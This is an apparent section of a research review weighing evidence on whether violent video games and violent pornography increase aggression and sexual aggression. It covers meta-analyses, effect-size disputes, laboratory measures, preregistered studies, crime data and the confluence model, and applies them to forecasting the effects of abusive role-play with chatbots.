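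Technology Liberation Front's *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020) presented the APA's change in position as a slow reversal. That overstates the change, since the 2015 resolution already had not linked violent games to violent crime. The APA also kept its finding of a "small, reliable association" with milder behaviour such as yelling and pushing, as quoted in Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*. That finding is weak support for a forecast about rape or partner abuse.

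In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020), Ferguson and two colleagues challenged even the milder finding. They had difficulty reproducing the meta-analysis behind the 2015 resolution. Some of the studies it included did not appear to contain relevant data, and it left out many others that were available. In their own analysis, violent games had a negligible relationship with aggressive behaviour and small ones with aggressive thoughts and feelings.

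The team found that violent games were more strongly linked to desensitisation than to aggression. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, does not mention this. It is perhaps their most relevant result for abusive role-play, and they were sceptical about the link to aggression. They caution that weak methods and researchers' expectations seem to have inflated the effects, especially in experiments. Still, someone who accepts their null result on aggression cannot cite the same paper as evidence against desensitisation.

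### Does a correlation below 0.10 matter?

Ferguson told Scientific American that the effect Prescott and colleagues found was so small that it was essentially meaningless. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for 0.64 per cent of the variation in aggression. Johannes Breuer, a psychologist in Germany, said that, by a common rule of thumb, effects below 0.1 are trivial.

Hull responded by citing an earlier study that had found an effect of 0.083. It followed children who had not been sent to the principal's office in the previous month. Over the next eight months, 4.8 per cent of those who rarely played violent games were sent there for fighting, compared with 9 per cent of those who played them often. If the two groups were the same size, that difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. A correlation that explains less than 1 per cent of the variation can therefore correspond to nearly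 double the risk of an uncommon event, so Ferguson's percentage makes the effect sound smaller than it is. But Hull's figures do not show that the games caused the fights, because one month without being sent to the principal's office is weak evidence that the two groups were alike to begin with.

The usual benchmarks, which call a correlation of 0.1 small and 0.3 medium, are not much help either. Owens, Potter and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibrating expectations about effect size*, examined correlations among 161 variables in a large sample of nine- and ten-year-olds, and argue that these benchmarks do not match the effects psychologists typically find. Drummond and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.10 before they began, which at least prevented them from picking one to suit the result, but they accept that it is debatable. One reviewer of their paper wanted a cut-off of about 0.04 and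 another about 0.2.

The General Aggression Model does not specify how large an effect must be to count as meaningful, which has kept the dispute going. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) defend their study of Czech adolescents against a reanalysis by Teng and Bushman. They object that Teng and Bushman treated some desensitisation effects as meaningful but called larger effects small when they pointed towards catharsis. Lacko and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, but they are right that a theory with no stated minimum effect is hard to refute.

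A better argument for scepticism is that imperfect studies can produce correlations even when there is no effect. Suppose a trait the researchers did not measure, such as impulsiveness, correlates at 0.25 with both violent play and aggression. That alone would create a correlation of about 0.06 between play and aggression (0.25 × 0.25). Children who exaggerate on every question would add to it. Even a sample of 21,000 does not reduce errors of this kind.

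Drummond and colleagues found some evidence of such errors. They gave each study up to six points for good practice, such as preregistration and independent ratings of how violent a game is. Studies with more points found smaller effects. In an exploratory analysis, the average effect in studies that followed more of the practices was 0.012, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average effect was 0.114 in studies whose literature reviews cited no contrary findings, compared with 0.032 in the rest. Drummond and colleagues take this difference as a sign that researchers' expectations influence results. Another possible explanation is that researchers who have found a large effect feel less need to discuss null results.

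An unreliable questionnaire usually weakens a correlation, so the true figure could be higher than 0.06. Drummond and colleagues accept this in theory but think that loose measures more often let researchers pick the analysis that gives the larger result. The pattern in their data fits that view, although six points are a crude measure of quality. Anderson and colleagues had found the opposite pattern when they scored a different set of studies using different quality criteria.

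People who think small effects matter often argue that they accumulate. In one version of this argument, each month of play adds a little to the effect. Drummond and colleagues expected that, if this were true, studies with longer gaps between measurements would find larger effects, but the effects were slightly smaller. This is only weak evidence against accumulation, because a study with a four-year gap may measure play only at the start. Some of the children will have stopped playing since then, so a longer gap doesn't necessarily mean more play.

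In the other version of the argument, a shift too small to notice in any one player could still mean many more fights across millions of players. This is sound if the effect is causal, but a large audience does not make a causal effect more likely. If unmeasured traits account for all of the 0.06, the games cause no extra fights, however many people play. The argument also depends on the size of the audience, which is very large for violent games but still unknown for abusive role-play.

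## Do the findings on games survive better measures and replication?

The larger findings on games mostly do not survive better measures and replication. When researchers chose their analysis in advance, assigned people to play for weeks or used game companies' records of play, they generally found no effect of violent games on aggression. These results are hard to reconcile with the correlation of about 0.2 in the 2010 meta-analysis. But the main studies were too small or too imprecise to rule out a correlation of 0.06, and none measured abuse of a partner.

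### How laboratories measure aggression

Experimenters can't let volunteers injure each other, so they measure milder acts or only thoughts. *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (Hilgard et al., 2019) describes a typical experiment on games, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to play a violent game such as Doom or a nonviolent one such as Myst, then measure aggressive thoughts, feelings or behaviour.

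Word-completion tasks measure aggressive thoughts. Volunteers fill in fragments such as "KI__", which could become "kiss" or "kill", and the score is the share of aggressive words. A higher score after a session of shooting monsters need not reflect any wish to hurt someone.

The hot sauce test comes closer to behaviour. A volunteer is told that a stranger dislikes spicy food, then decides how much hot sauce the stranger must eat. The volunteer believes that someone will suffer, which fits the definition of aggression. But the experimenter supplied the sauce and asked for a portion, so a large one may be more of a prank than an attack. *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, a small experiment that used chilli sauce, found no larger rise in aggression after a violent online game than after a neutral one. The paper acknowledges doubts about whether the sauce measures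 aggression accurately.

The most common measure is the competitive reaction time task, or noise-blast task. Volunteers believe they are racing a stranger to press a button. The winner of each round sends the loser a blast of noise, and volunteers choose the volume and often the duration of the blasts they send. There is no stranger, and a computer program decides who wins and how loud the "opponent's" blasts are. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

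Volunteers may choose a loud blast for reasons other than aggression, such as deterring the opponent or competing. They also copy the opponent's settings. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found that in one experiment the opponent's settings in the previous round accounted for about a third of the variation in each volunteer's own settings.

### Many scores from one dataset

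In a typical noise-blast session, volunteers set the volume and duration of a blast in each of 25 rounds, and researchers have turned these settings into a single score in many ways. Some use the volume in the first round, because nobody has provoked the volunteer yet. Others average the volume over all rounds, average it only after losses, multiply it by the duration, or count the blasts at levels 8 to 10 on a ten-point scale.

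Elson and colleagues applied 13 of these methods to an experiment in which 84 people played a shooting game for 12 minutes. Some had a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, while others had a toy gun that fired tennis balls. The results below include a count of quiet blasts, which the researchers added to explain a puzzle in the other scores.

| Score | p-value | What a paper could have reported |
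|---|---|---|
| Number of loud blasts (levels 8 to 10) | Below 0.001 | The violent game increases aggression |
| Average volume after losing a round | 0.045 | The violent game increases aggression |
| Average volume over all rounds | 0.074 | No significant effect |
| Average of volume times duration | 0.099 | No significant effect |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 | No significant effect |
| Number of quiet blasts (levels 1 to 3) | 0.002 | The violent game decreases aggression |

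People who played the violent version chose more of the loudest blasts and more of the quietest, which largely cancelled out in the average.

This freedom to choose among scores can produce a positive result when there is no effect. If 13 scores were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49 per cent. Real scores overlap because they come from the same rounds, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who tries several scores may sincerely conclude that the significant one is the most sensible.

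*The competitive reaction time task (2019)* defends flexible scoring because it lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses, and a study of unprovoked aggression does need a different score from a study of revenge. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms (2019)* found that the task's relations with personality traits vary only slightly with the scoring method, which suggests that the scores partly measure the same thing. But even slight variation matters when the effect being studied is small. Researchers can keep the task and avoid this problem by choosing one score before they collect data.

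Researchers have also measured exposure to violent games inconsistently. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, describe three papers that used the same survey of young people in Singapore but calculated violent play differently. In one, a low score for how often players help each other counted towards violent play. Another team noticed a similar inconsistency and preregistered a new analysis of an existing dataset. In Public Health Post's *Predicting Youth Aggression*, the team reports that children who played more aggressive games showed no more problem behaviour than those who played fewer.

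Journals have retracted a few papers on violent media, but the retractions have little effect on the pooled estimates. In 2017 *Communication Research* retracted *Boom, Headshot!*, in which Whitaker and Bushman had reported that a violent shooting game improved students' aim with a realistic gun, after other researchers found discrepancies in the data. That paper measured marksmanship rather than aggression. *Youth & Society* later retracted two papers by Qian Zhang and colleagues, whose statistics Hilgard had questioned. Those papers reported experiments and appeared after 2015, too late for the two older meta-analyses, and the two newer ones pooled only longitudinal studies. A new meta-analysis of experiments would have to exclude Zhang's papers.

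### Three stricter tests

In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before the results are known. The journal then can't reject the study for finding no effect, and readers can see whether the researchers changed their scoring.

Przybylski and Weinstein used this format to survey 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their carers. The carer rated the teenager's conduct over the past month and then left the room. The teenager named the three games they had played most and estimated the hours spent on each. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up whether each game had a violence badge in the European rating system. Teenagers who exaggerate could not inflate the correlation as easily, because other people rated both their conduct and their games.

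Przybylski and Weinstein found a correlation of 0.01 between violent play and carers' ratings, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.08 to 0.10, after controlling for gender and four self-rated scales of aggressive personality. They also found no sign of a tipping point above which heavy play went with more aggression. They called the effect "statistically and practically insignificant". But they had designed the study to detect a correlation of 0.20, based on earlier surveys. Their interval excludes 0.20 but includes 0.06 and 0.08, the two main estimates from longitudinal research. A survey needs about 2,200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06.

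A survey can't show what violent games do to people who would not have chosen them, and most experiments last less than an hour. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, assigned adults to play Grand Theft Auto V, The Sims 3 or no game for two months. Before and after, participants took a large battery of tests of aggression, empathy, impulsivity and sexist attitudes. Ellwood (2021), in *Longitudinal study finds no evidence that violent video games lead to aggression*, reports that daily play of the violent game had virtually no impact on aggression or helpfulness.

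The Sims 3 contains some violence, which *Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* likens to cartoon humour, so the group that played no game provides a cleaner comparison. The more serious weakness is that each group had only about 25 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.8, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37. The trial is therefore good evidence that two months of Grand Theft Auto does not greatly change ordinary adults, but it provides almost no evidence about whether there is an effect as small as 0.06.

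*Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger sample and did not rely on players' memories of how much they had played. The publishers of Apex Legends and Outriders supplied records of when 2,580 players had been online over six weeks. The players also reported, up to three times, how often they had felt angry in the previous two weeks. The researchers compared each player with that player's own average, so stable differences between calm and hostile people could not produce the result.

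When people played an hour a day more than usual, their anger over the next two weeks was a negligible 0.01 to 0.02 points lower on a seven-point scale. But the estimate for Apex Legends was imprecise. At the upper end of its confidence interval, 1.6 extra hours a day would raise anger by half a point. Only 0.18 per cent of the Apex Legends players and 2.78 per cent of the Outriders players whom the publishers invited agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of those who answered the first survey answered the third. Johannes and colleagues point out that people who find these games relaxing may have been more willing to take part. The study also measured only angry feelings, with a single question, and not whether players harmed anyone.

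### Preregistered experiments, and players who guess the hypothesis

The trend extends beyond these three studies. By 2020, Drummond and colleagues knew of perhaps 10 to 12 preregistered studies of violent games, most of which had found no effect. In the laboratory, Hilgard et al. varied a game's violence and difficulty and found that neither affected aggressive behaviour. They suggest in the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression* that researchers may need to reconsider whether such experiments are useful for studying the causes of aggression.

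But some of their participants had worked out the experiment's purpose, and preregistration doesn't prevent that. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024), in *The Game Within the Game*, tested how much this affects results in two experiments, with 788 and 1,182 people. They told some participants that researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and others that researchers wanted to confirm that they have no effect. Violent play was associated with aggression only in the "no effect" group. Regular players appeared less aggressive when they believed that researchers expected harm.

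Critics of the older experiments usually worry that volunteers act aggressively to please the experimenter. Seetahul and Greitemeyer found that regular players instead held back their aggression, perhaps to defend their hobby, so some null results may underestimate the effect of games. This bias could be stronger in a study of abusive role-play, because people who engage in it have more to be embarrassed about than people who play shooters.

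### The 2025 reanalysis

Przybylski and Weinstein made their data public, and other researchers have used them to reach the opposite conclusion. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression (2025)* reports that violent play is associated with aggressive behaviour in these data when the analysis uses a more detailed coding of game violence and fewer controls. The argument closely follows *Media effects research*, a doctoral dissertation at Iowa State University by Miles-Novelo (2022). Miles-Novelo's advisers included Craig Anderson.

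One of the reanalysis's three main criticisms is that the carers' questionnaire is a poor measure of aggression. This is fair, because only one of the five items is about fighting or bullying. The others include lying, stealing and disobedience, so the questionnaire could miss an effect confined to fighting.

Another criticism is that the original coding of games was crude, and a violence badge does treat very different games alike. But Przybylski and Weinstein also tried giving more weight to games with higher age ratings, and separately tried using North American content labels, and neither changed the result. The choice of measure can still matter a lot. In their table of simple correlations, hours of violent play correlate with carers' ratings at 0.078, while playing any violent game correlates with them at -0.149.

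The most important criticism is overcontrol, the risk that adjusting for hostility removes part of the games' effect. That risk is high here because the controls overlapped heavily with the outcome. One item on the personality scales is "Given enough provocation, I may hit another person", and self-rated physical aggression correlated at 0.62 with the carers' ratings.

The critics are right that 0.01 is not a good estimate of the total effect of violent games. But removing the personality scales reintroduces selection effects, so a positive result from that analysis does not show that the games made anyone aggressive.

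The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. With the original coding and no controls, the correlation was 0.078. Boys play more violent games and get higher ratings for aggression, so adjusting for gender alone would lower the correlation to about 0.065, almost exactly what the longitudinal studies found. The plausible causal effect in these data is therefore between about zero and 0.08, before allowing for sampling error. A better coding of games might raise the upper end, but it would not remove selection effects.

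Measuring the same teenagers repeatedly makes it somewhat easier to tell whether violent games increase aggression or aggressive teenagers choose violent games. The Czech study by Lacko and colleagues followed 3,010 teenagers and found no evidence that violent games increase physical aggression, according to The Star's *Do violent video games make young people more aggressive?* (2024). *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), Teng and Bushman's reanalysis of the study, found that teenagers who generally played more violent games were considerably more aggressive than those who played fewer. But the association within individuals over time was negative, so the same teenager tended, if anything, to be less aggressive with more violent play. If aggressive teenagers choose violent games, the difference between teenagers would appear even if the games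 had no effect.

The reanalysis does not fully support either side. More violent play also predicted a later fall in cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel, but not in affective empathy, the tendency to share those feelings. Teng and Bushman also criticize the Czech study for excessive missing data and questionable measures. If they are right, the negative result for aggression deserves caution too.

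### Crime after a game or film comes out

Crime figures cover serious violence and don't depend on players' own reports. The simplest argument from these figures is that youth violence in the United States fell to 40-year lows while video games spread. About 230 scholars made this point in an open letter, which the magazine Reason quotes. They did not credit games with the decline. Too much else changed over those decades for the trend to reveal a small effect in either direction.

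Release dates offer a better test, because a popular film or game reaches a large audience at once. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, compared assaults in the United States on days when violent films drew larger or smaller audiences, from 1995 to 2004. For each extra million people who watched a violent film, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by even more in the six hours after midnight. They found no sign of a rise over the following three weeks.

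Their explanation is that violent films attract young men who are prone to fighting, and while these men sit in a cinema they are neither fighting nor drinking. This has little to do with how the content of the films affects them. Economists call it incapacitation, the same term they use for prison preventing crime by keeping offenders off the streets. Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016), in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, compared US sales of best-selling games with crime figures from 2005 to 2011. They found no increase in crime and perhaps a decrease, which incapacitation could also explain.

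A fall in crime just after a game's release does not show whether the game has a lasting effect on aggression. Suppose, as an invented example, that the buyers of a new game normally commit 40 assaults a week between them. For three weeks they stay at home and play, and the number drops to 20 a week, which prevents 60 assaults. Suppose the game also makes them slightly more aggressive from then on, adding 2 per cent, or 0.8 assaults a week. A study of the first month or two would find a clear fall in crime. After about 75 more weeks, the extra assaults would outnumber those prevented, but an increase of less than one a week would be too small to detect in national crime figures.

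These studies are still evidence against the claim that violent media quickly cause a wave of violence. Any immediate increase would have to be smaller than the reduction from keeping people occupied. Studies of crime and access to pornography have the same timing problem.

Incapacitation is also a poor basis for predicting partner abuse. A man who stays in to play a game or role-play with a chatbot is away from strangers in bars but may spend more time around his partner. Total assaults could fall while violence at home stayed the same or rose.

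### The missing outcome

A correlation of 0.2 now looks too high as an estimate of how much violent games affect everyday aggression. Researchers still disagree about whether the games cause any of the much smaller link that remains, though better measures have narrowed the dispute.

The choice of outcomes is a bigger limitation for a forecast about abusive role-play. The researchers measured noise blasts, carers' ratings, anger, questionnaire scores and recorded crime. None of the stricter studies asked players' partners about threats, control or forced sex. The test of sexist attitudes in the trial by Kühn and colleagues came closest, but it didn't measure behaviour. The groups in that trial also had only about 25 people each, and the players were playing a game about criminals, not acting out the abuse of a partner.

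## Does pornography, especially violent pornography, increase sexual aggression?

Many surveys about pornography ask people whether they have pressured, threatened or forced someone into sex, an outcome the game studies did not measure. These surveys provide little evidence that pornography in general makes men sexually aggressive. Men who watch violent pornography report more sexual aggression than other men, but the gap narrows a good deal when researchers account for other differences between the two groups. Nobody has shown that violent pornography causes the remaining difference.

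### Three meta-analyses

Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression*, pooled 22 studies of the general population in seven countries. People who used more pornography were more likely to have committed acts of sexual aggression. This held for men and women, inside and outside the United States, and in both longitudinal studies and one-off surveys. Kohut, Landripet and Štulhofer (2020), in *Testing the Confluence Model of the Association Between Pornography Use*, report that the meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.30 for verbal sexual aggression, such as harassment, and 0.20 for physical sexual aggression, but they think both figures are too high.

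Christopher Ferguson, the critic of research on violent games, and the criminologist Richard Hartley were more sceptical. In *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020), they found no evidence that nonviolent pornography is linked to sexual aggression. Violent pornography was weakly correlated with it, but they could not tell whether watching it made people more sexually aggressive or whether sexually aggressive people were more likely to watch it.

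The largest of the three, *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes* (Burnay, Kepes and Bushman, 2021), pooled 166 studies with 124,236 participants and found correlations for both violent and nonviolent material. Kepes and Bushman were on the other side of the games dispute, having earlier defended the research on violent games.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Outcome | Estimate |
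|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 22 general-population studies, 20,820 people | Acts of sexual aggression | 0.30 for verbal acts, 0.20 for physical acts |
| Ferguson and Hartley | More than 50 experiments, surveys and population studies | Sexual aggression and laboratory aggression | No clear link for nonviolent pornography, a weak one for violent |
| Burnay and colleagues | 166 studies of sexualised media, 124,236 people | Aggressive thoughts, feelings, attitudes and behaviour | 0.15 for nonviolent material, 0.25 for violent |

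All three point to violent content as the greater concern, although Wright and colleagues put this tentatively. The University of Texas at San Antonio, where Hartley works, announced that the findings suggest "no connection between pornography consumption and sexual violence" (UTSA, 2020), but it left out the weak correlation for violent pornography reported in the paper's abstract.

### Why the estimates differ

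Burnay and colleagues used a much broader category, "sexualised media", which ranges from adverts with scantily clothed women to hardcore pornography. They also defined the outcome more broadly, and 180 of the 321 results they pooled concern attitudes such as sexism or the belief that victims are to blame for rape. For behaviour alone, the correlation was 0.19 for sexualised media and 0.33 for violent sexualised media. But "behaviour" includes giving electric shocks in a laboratory and non-sexual aggression reported in surveys, so 0.33 is not the correlation between violent pornography and sexual assault.

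The results also varied widely between studies. For violent material, Burnay and colleagues give a 90 per cent prediction interval of -0.05 to 0.52, which means the true correlation in a new study would probably fall somewhere between about zero and a strong link. The average of 0.25 is therefore a poor guide to what researchers would find with different people or different material.

Statistical controls explain much of the gap between Wright's team and the sceptics. Kohut and colleagues object that many of the 22 studies did not control for traits that could lead to both pornography use and sexual aggression, and that Wright and colleagues sometimes used the uncontrolled figure even when a controlled one was available. In their example, a study of American adolescents by Ybarra and others, the correlation was 0.23 with controls. Wright and colleagues entered the uncontrolled figure of 0.38,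 then raised it to 0.43 to allow for unreliable measures. That correction is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the influence of those traits, and here it enlarged a figure that already included their influence.

Ferguson and Hartley found smaller effects in studies that followed more good practices and larger ones in studies that cited only supportive research, as Drummond and colleagues did for games. According to a review of the field in *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* (Dowling and Doherty, 2025), Ferguson and Hartley found that neither violent nor non-violent pornography had a statistically significant effect on aggression in experiments. In one-off surveys, violent pornography had a small, statistically significant correlation with sexual violence, but correcting for publication bias reduced it to just below the threshold Ferguson and Hartley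 had set for practical importance.

Burnay and colleagues are less worried about publication bias. For violent material, the average effect was 0.28 in published studies and 0.25 in unpublished ones. That similarity is reassuring, but there were only five unpublished results. After running their own checks, they judged that publication bias or a few extreme results had probably distorted the average for experiments on violent material.

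Longitudinal studies would help most, but there are very few on violent pornography. Neither Ferguson and Hartley nor Burnay and colleagues had enough to pool. Dowling and Doherty cite two, one of American adolescents and one of Brazilian students, in which people who watched violent pornography were slightly more likely to report sexual violence later. There are more longitudinal studies of nonviolent pornography, for which Ferguson and Hartley found especially weak evidence of a link to sexual aggression.

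The uncontrolled correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 are best read as upper limits on the effect of pornography, because they also reflect whatever led people to choose it. The controlled figures are small, though some may be too low because the studies controlled for too much.

### Does pornography matter mainly for men already at risk?

A small average effect could mean that pornography affects nobody much or that it affects a few men a lot. The psychologist Neil Malamuth has argued for the second possibility since the 1980s. In his confluence model, two characteristics make a man more likely to be sexually aggressive towards women. One is hostile masculinity, a defensive and distrustful attitude to women combined with sexual pleasure in controlling them. The other is impersonal sex, a preference for casual sex without emotional attachment. The model treats pornography, especially violent pornography,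 as a secondary factor that further increases the risk in men who already score high on both.

In statistical terms, this is a prediction about interactions. A model of the risk of sexual aggression would include hostile masculinity (H), impersonal sex (S) and pornography use (P), along with their products, such as H × P and H × S × P. If the coefficients on those products are positive, the same increase in pornography use goes with a larger increase in risk among men with high H and S. If they are zero, the relationship between pornography use and risk doesn't depend on H or S, and there may be no relationship at all.

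Several one-off surveys, mostly of young North American men, have found such interactions, but they are weaker support for the model than they seem. Most asked only how much pornography a man used. Kohut and colleagues mention that men who score high on hostile masculinity and impersonal sex say a larger share of the pornography they watch is violent or coercive. The same amount of use may therefore include more violent material for high-risk men than for low-risk men, and the interaction could appear even if both would react to the same film in the same way. It could also appear if the men's tastes reflected an existing inclination and the films had no effect.

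Kohut and colleagues ran what they describe as the first longitudinal test of the model to include pornography. They surveyed 936 boys in Zagreb and 743 in Rijeka, aged about 16 at the start, roughly every five months. They checked whether hostile masculinity, impersonal sex and pornography use at one survey predicted sexual aggression at the next. Pornography use did not predict sexual aggression in either city, alone or in combination with the other two. Hostile masculinity predicted it in Rijeka, but not after they controlled for traits such as sensation seeking.

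The null result is hard to dismiss because it appeared in two samples and the team had registered its plan in advance, though it later changed parts of the analysis. But the data were weaker than the sample sizes suggest. Only 21 per cent of the Zagreb boys and 56 per cent of the Rijeka boys had complete data. Boys with missing data tended to score higher on hostile masculinity and to have had more sexual partners, so data were most likely to be missing for the boys the model is about. Kohut and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which raised the rate of sexual aggression from 3–8 per cent per survey to 9–11 per cent.

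The study also measured sexual aggression with a single question, which asked about kissing, touching or doing anything else sexual with someone who did not want it. In Zagreb, boys' answers at different surveys correlated at only 0.01 to 0.23, so other measures are unlikely to predict them. The boys reported how often they used pornography, not whether it was violent. The study is good evidence against a large effect of ordinary pornography on teenage boys, but a test of violent pornography in adult men could still find a different result.

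Hald and Malamuth (2015) tested a related idea in an experiment. According to Kohut and colleagues, exposure to pornography increased attitudes supporting violence against women, but only in men low in agreeableness, a trait that includes warmth and trust towards others. Because the experimenters controlled who saw the pornography, the men's existing tastes can't explain the change. This is the best evidence that some men react differently to the same material. But the experimenters did not test hostile masculinity and impersonal sex together, and they measured attitudes rather than behaviour.

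The Australian study by Dowling and Doherty, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology in December 2025, supports one part of the model and goes against another. They surveyed 1,915 heterosexual men aged 20 to 45 about the pornography they had watched more than a year earlier and any sexual violence they had committed in the past year. Men who had watched any pornography were no more likely to report sexual violence than men who had watched none. Men who had watched violent pornography were more than twice as likely to report it, but most of that difference disappeared after controls and the rest was not statistically significant. More frequent viewing of violent pornography was associated with a small increase in the probability of sexual violence, which remained significant after controls.

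Consistent with the confluence model, hostile sexism and an impersonal attitude to sex accounted for a little under half of that increase. But the model also predicts that these attitudes should explain the most among high-risk men, and the survey found the opposite. They accounted for more than half of the link among men who had never committed sexual violence before the past year, but none of it among men who had. Perhaps the second group's attitudes were already fixed before that year.

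Dowling and Doherty say that their design rules out causal claims, but one of their headline conclusions refers to violent pornography "strengthening" these attitudes. The survey can't show that, because it measured attitudes at the end of the year in which the violence took place. Some men may have become more hostile to women after the violence, perhaps to excuse it. The survey also counted a wide range of acts as "sexual violence", including unwanted kisses, repeated pressure and rape.

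A man's reasons for using pornography may matter as well. In *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, Saqib and Davidson (2023) surveyed 412 men and found that those who used pornography to manage bad moods reported more sexual aggression, independently of the model's two main factors. The survey does not show that this use makes men aggressive, since men in worse moods might be more aggressive anyway. People also turn to chatbots for comfort, so a study of abusive role-play should ask users why they do it.

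### Violent pornography and the people who choose it

Violent pornography is the closest comparison for abusive role-play in the older research. Both can present coercion as sexually exciting, and people use both repeatedly and alone. Some early learning theories held that viewers of violent pornography come to associate violence with sexual pleasure and then look for the same reward in real life. If that is right, role-play that arouses its user should carry a similar risk, whether the violence is shown or described.

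The comparison has gaps, though. Among the studies that compared violent sexual material with neutral material, those whose format Burnay and colleagues could identify used film or a mixture of film and print. None used print alone or video games, the formats most like a chatbot. For sexualised media in general, Burnay and colleagues had expected games to have stronger effects than films because players take an active part, but the average effects were 0.12 for games and 0.19 for films, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the research also concerns men who watch men being violent to women, so it has little bearing on users who play the victim.

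It is unclear whether sexual content adds to the effect of violent media. When Burnay and colleagues compared violent sexualised media with violent media without sexual content, the correlation was only 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. They concluded that the violence mattered most. But eleven of the fourteen comparisons involved scantily clothed characters, not nudity, and at least ten came from video games, so they mostly show that revealing costumes add little to a violent game. Comparing violent pornography with an equally violent non-sexual film might give a different result.

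Selection is harder to rule out for violent pornography than for almost any other medium. Millions of people play a violent game because it is popular or their friends play it. Someone who regularly looks for scenes of sexual coercion has a more specific reason, and that reason may also affect how they treat partners. *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion* describes a revised confluence model in which aggressive sexual fantasies are the central link between sexual coercion and a man's background, including childhood abuse and callous traits. If this model is right, the fantasies could lead some men to both violent pornography and coercion, so the two would correlate even if the pornography had no effect.

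Controlling for fantasies would not fully solve the problem, because pornography might also strengthen them. Researchers would need to measure the fantasies before people started watching pornography. The problem is harder with role-play because users write much of the scene themselves, so its content partly reflects fantasies they already had.

In the Spanish study *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale*, Sanz-Barbero (2026) surveyed 2,181 adults aged 18 to 35 who watched pornography. Older surveys often let participants decide what counted as violent, but this one graded content at three levels: nonviolent material or domination without pain, coercive content, and explicit physical aggression. Exposure to more violent content had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of sexual violence, compared with 0.03 for measures of sexual function and how people rated their partners. If one participant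 who had committed sexual violence and one who had not were picked at random, the first would have the higher exposure score about three-quarters of the time.

The exposure scores also predicted being a victim of sexual violence, though less strongly. Learning to be aggressive can't explain that. Perhaps people who watch more violent content come to tolerate more from partners, or an abusive partner introduced them to it. A shared cause, such as childhood abuse, could also lead to both. Any of these might also account for some of the link with committing violence, and a single survey can't distinguish between them. Even so, a similar three-level scale would be a clear improvement on the single category of "violence" in studies of chatbot use.

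People who fear an effect often predict escalation, in which users get bored and look for harsher material. *The relationship between pornography use and harmful sexual attitudes and behaviours* (2020), a review for the UK Government Equalities Office, cites comments from pornography forums in which men describe losing interest in ordinary material. Such comments show that some users experience escalation, but not how many. Landripet, Štulhofer and Buško, in *Longitudinal Test of The Content Progression Thesis*, followed 249 Croatian schoolboys for two years and found that their preference for violent or coercive pornography fell over time. The change was unrelated to whether they were using more pornography. The sample was small and limited to teenagers who kept answering surveys, so the study doesn't rule out escalation in a minority, but it is evidence against escalation being typical.

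### Do people learn sexual scripts from pornography?

Pornography could change what people do during sex without making them want to hurt anyone. According to sexual script theory, people have scripts for sex, including ideas of what a partner is likely to enjoy. In one version of the theory, a viewer acquires a script from media, something later brings it to mind, and the viewer then applies it to a real situation. Someone who has learned to expect partners to enjoy rough treatment might be rough without asking and sincerely believe it was welcome.

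Pornography contains plenty of material for such a script. In a widely cited analysis of 304 scenes from best-selling videos of 2004 and 2005, 88 per cent contained physical aggression, mainly spanking, gagging and slapping. The targets were mostly women, and 95 per cent of targets responded neutrally or with pleasure. The researchers used a broad definition of aggression, and the videos were DVDs from before most people watched pornography online. The targets' reactions may matter more than the amount of aggression, because viewers learn from them that nobody minds. Users could learn the same thing from a chatbot character that always welcomes what they do.

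*Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts*, a study of German university students, examines whether people who think pornography is realistic have riskier sexual scripts and are more accepting of coercion, and whether these in turn are linked to sexual aggression. Considering realism is sensible because viewers who learn what happens in a scene have less reason to copy it if they regard it as pure fantasy. But students who already think coercion is normal may also find coercive pornography more realistic.

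Other studies have looked at particular beliefs. The Government Equalities Office's review describes a survey by Wright and Tokunaga in which men who used more pornography were more likely to see women as sex objects, and men who saw women this way were more accepting of violence against them. The survey found no direct link between pornography use and acceptance of violence. In a study by Miller and colleagues, men who had recently used pornography set in a workplace thought the average woman was more likely to have, and enjoy, that kind of sex with her boss. Script theory predicts this match between theme and belief, which a general trait such as hostility would not obviously produce. But the men may have chosen this pornography because they already found the scenario plausible.

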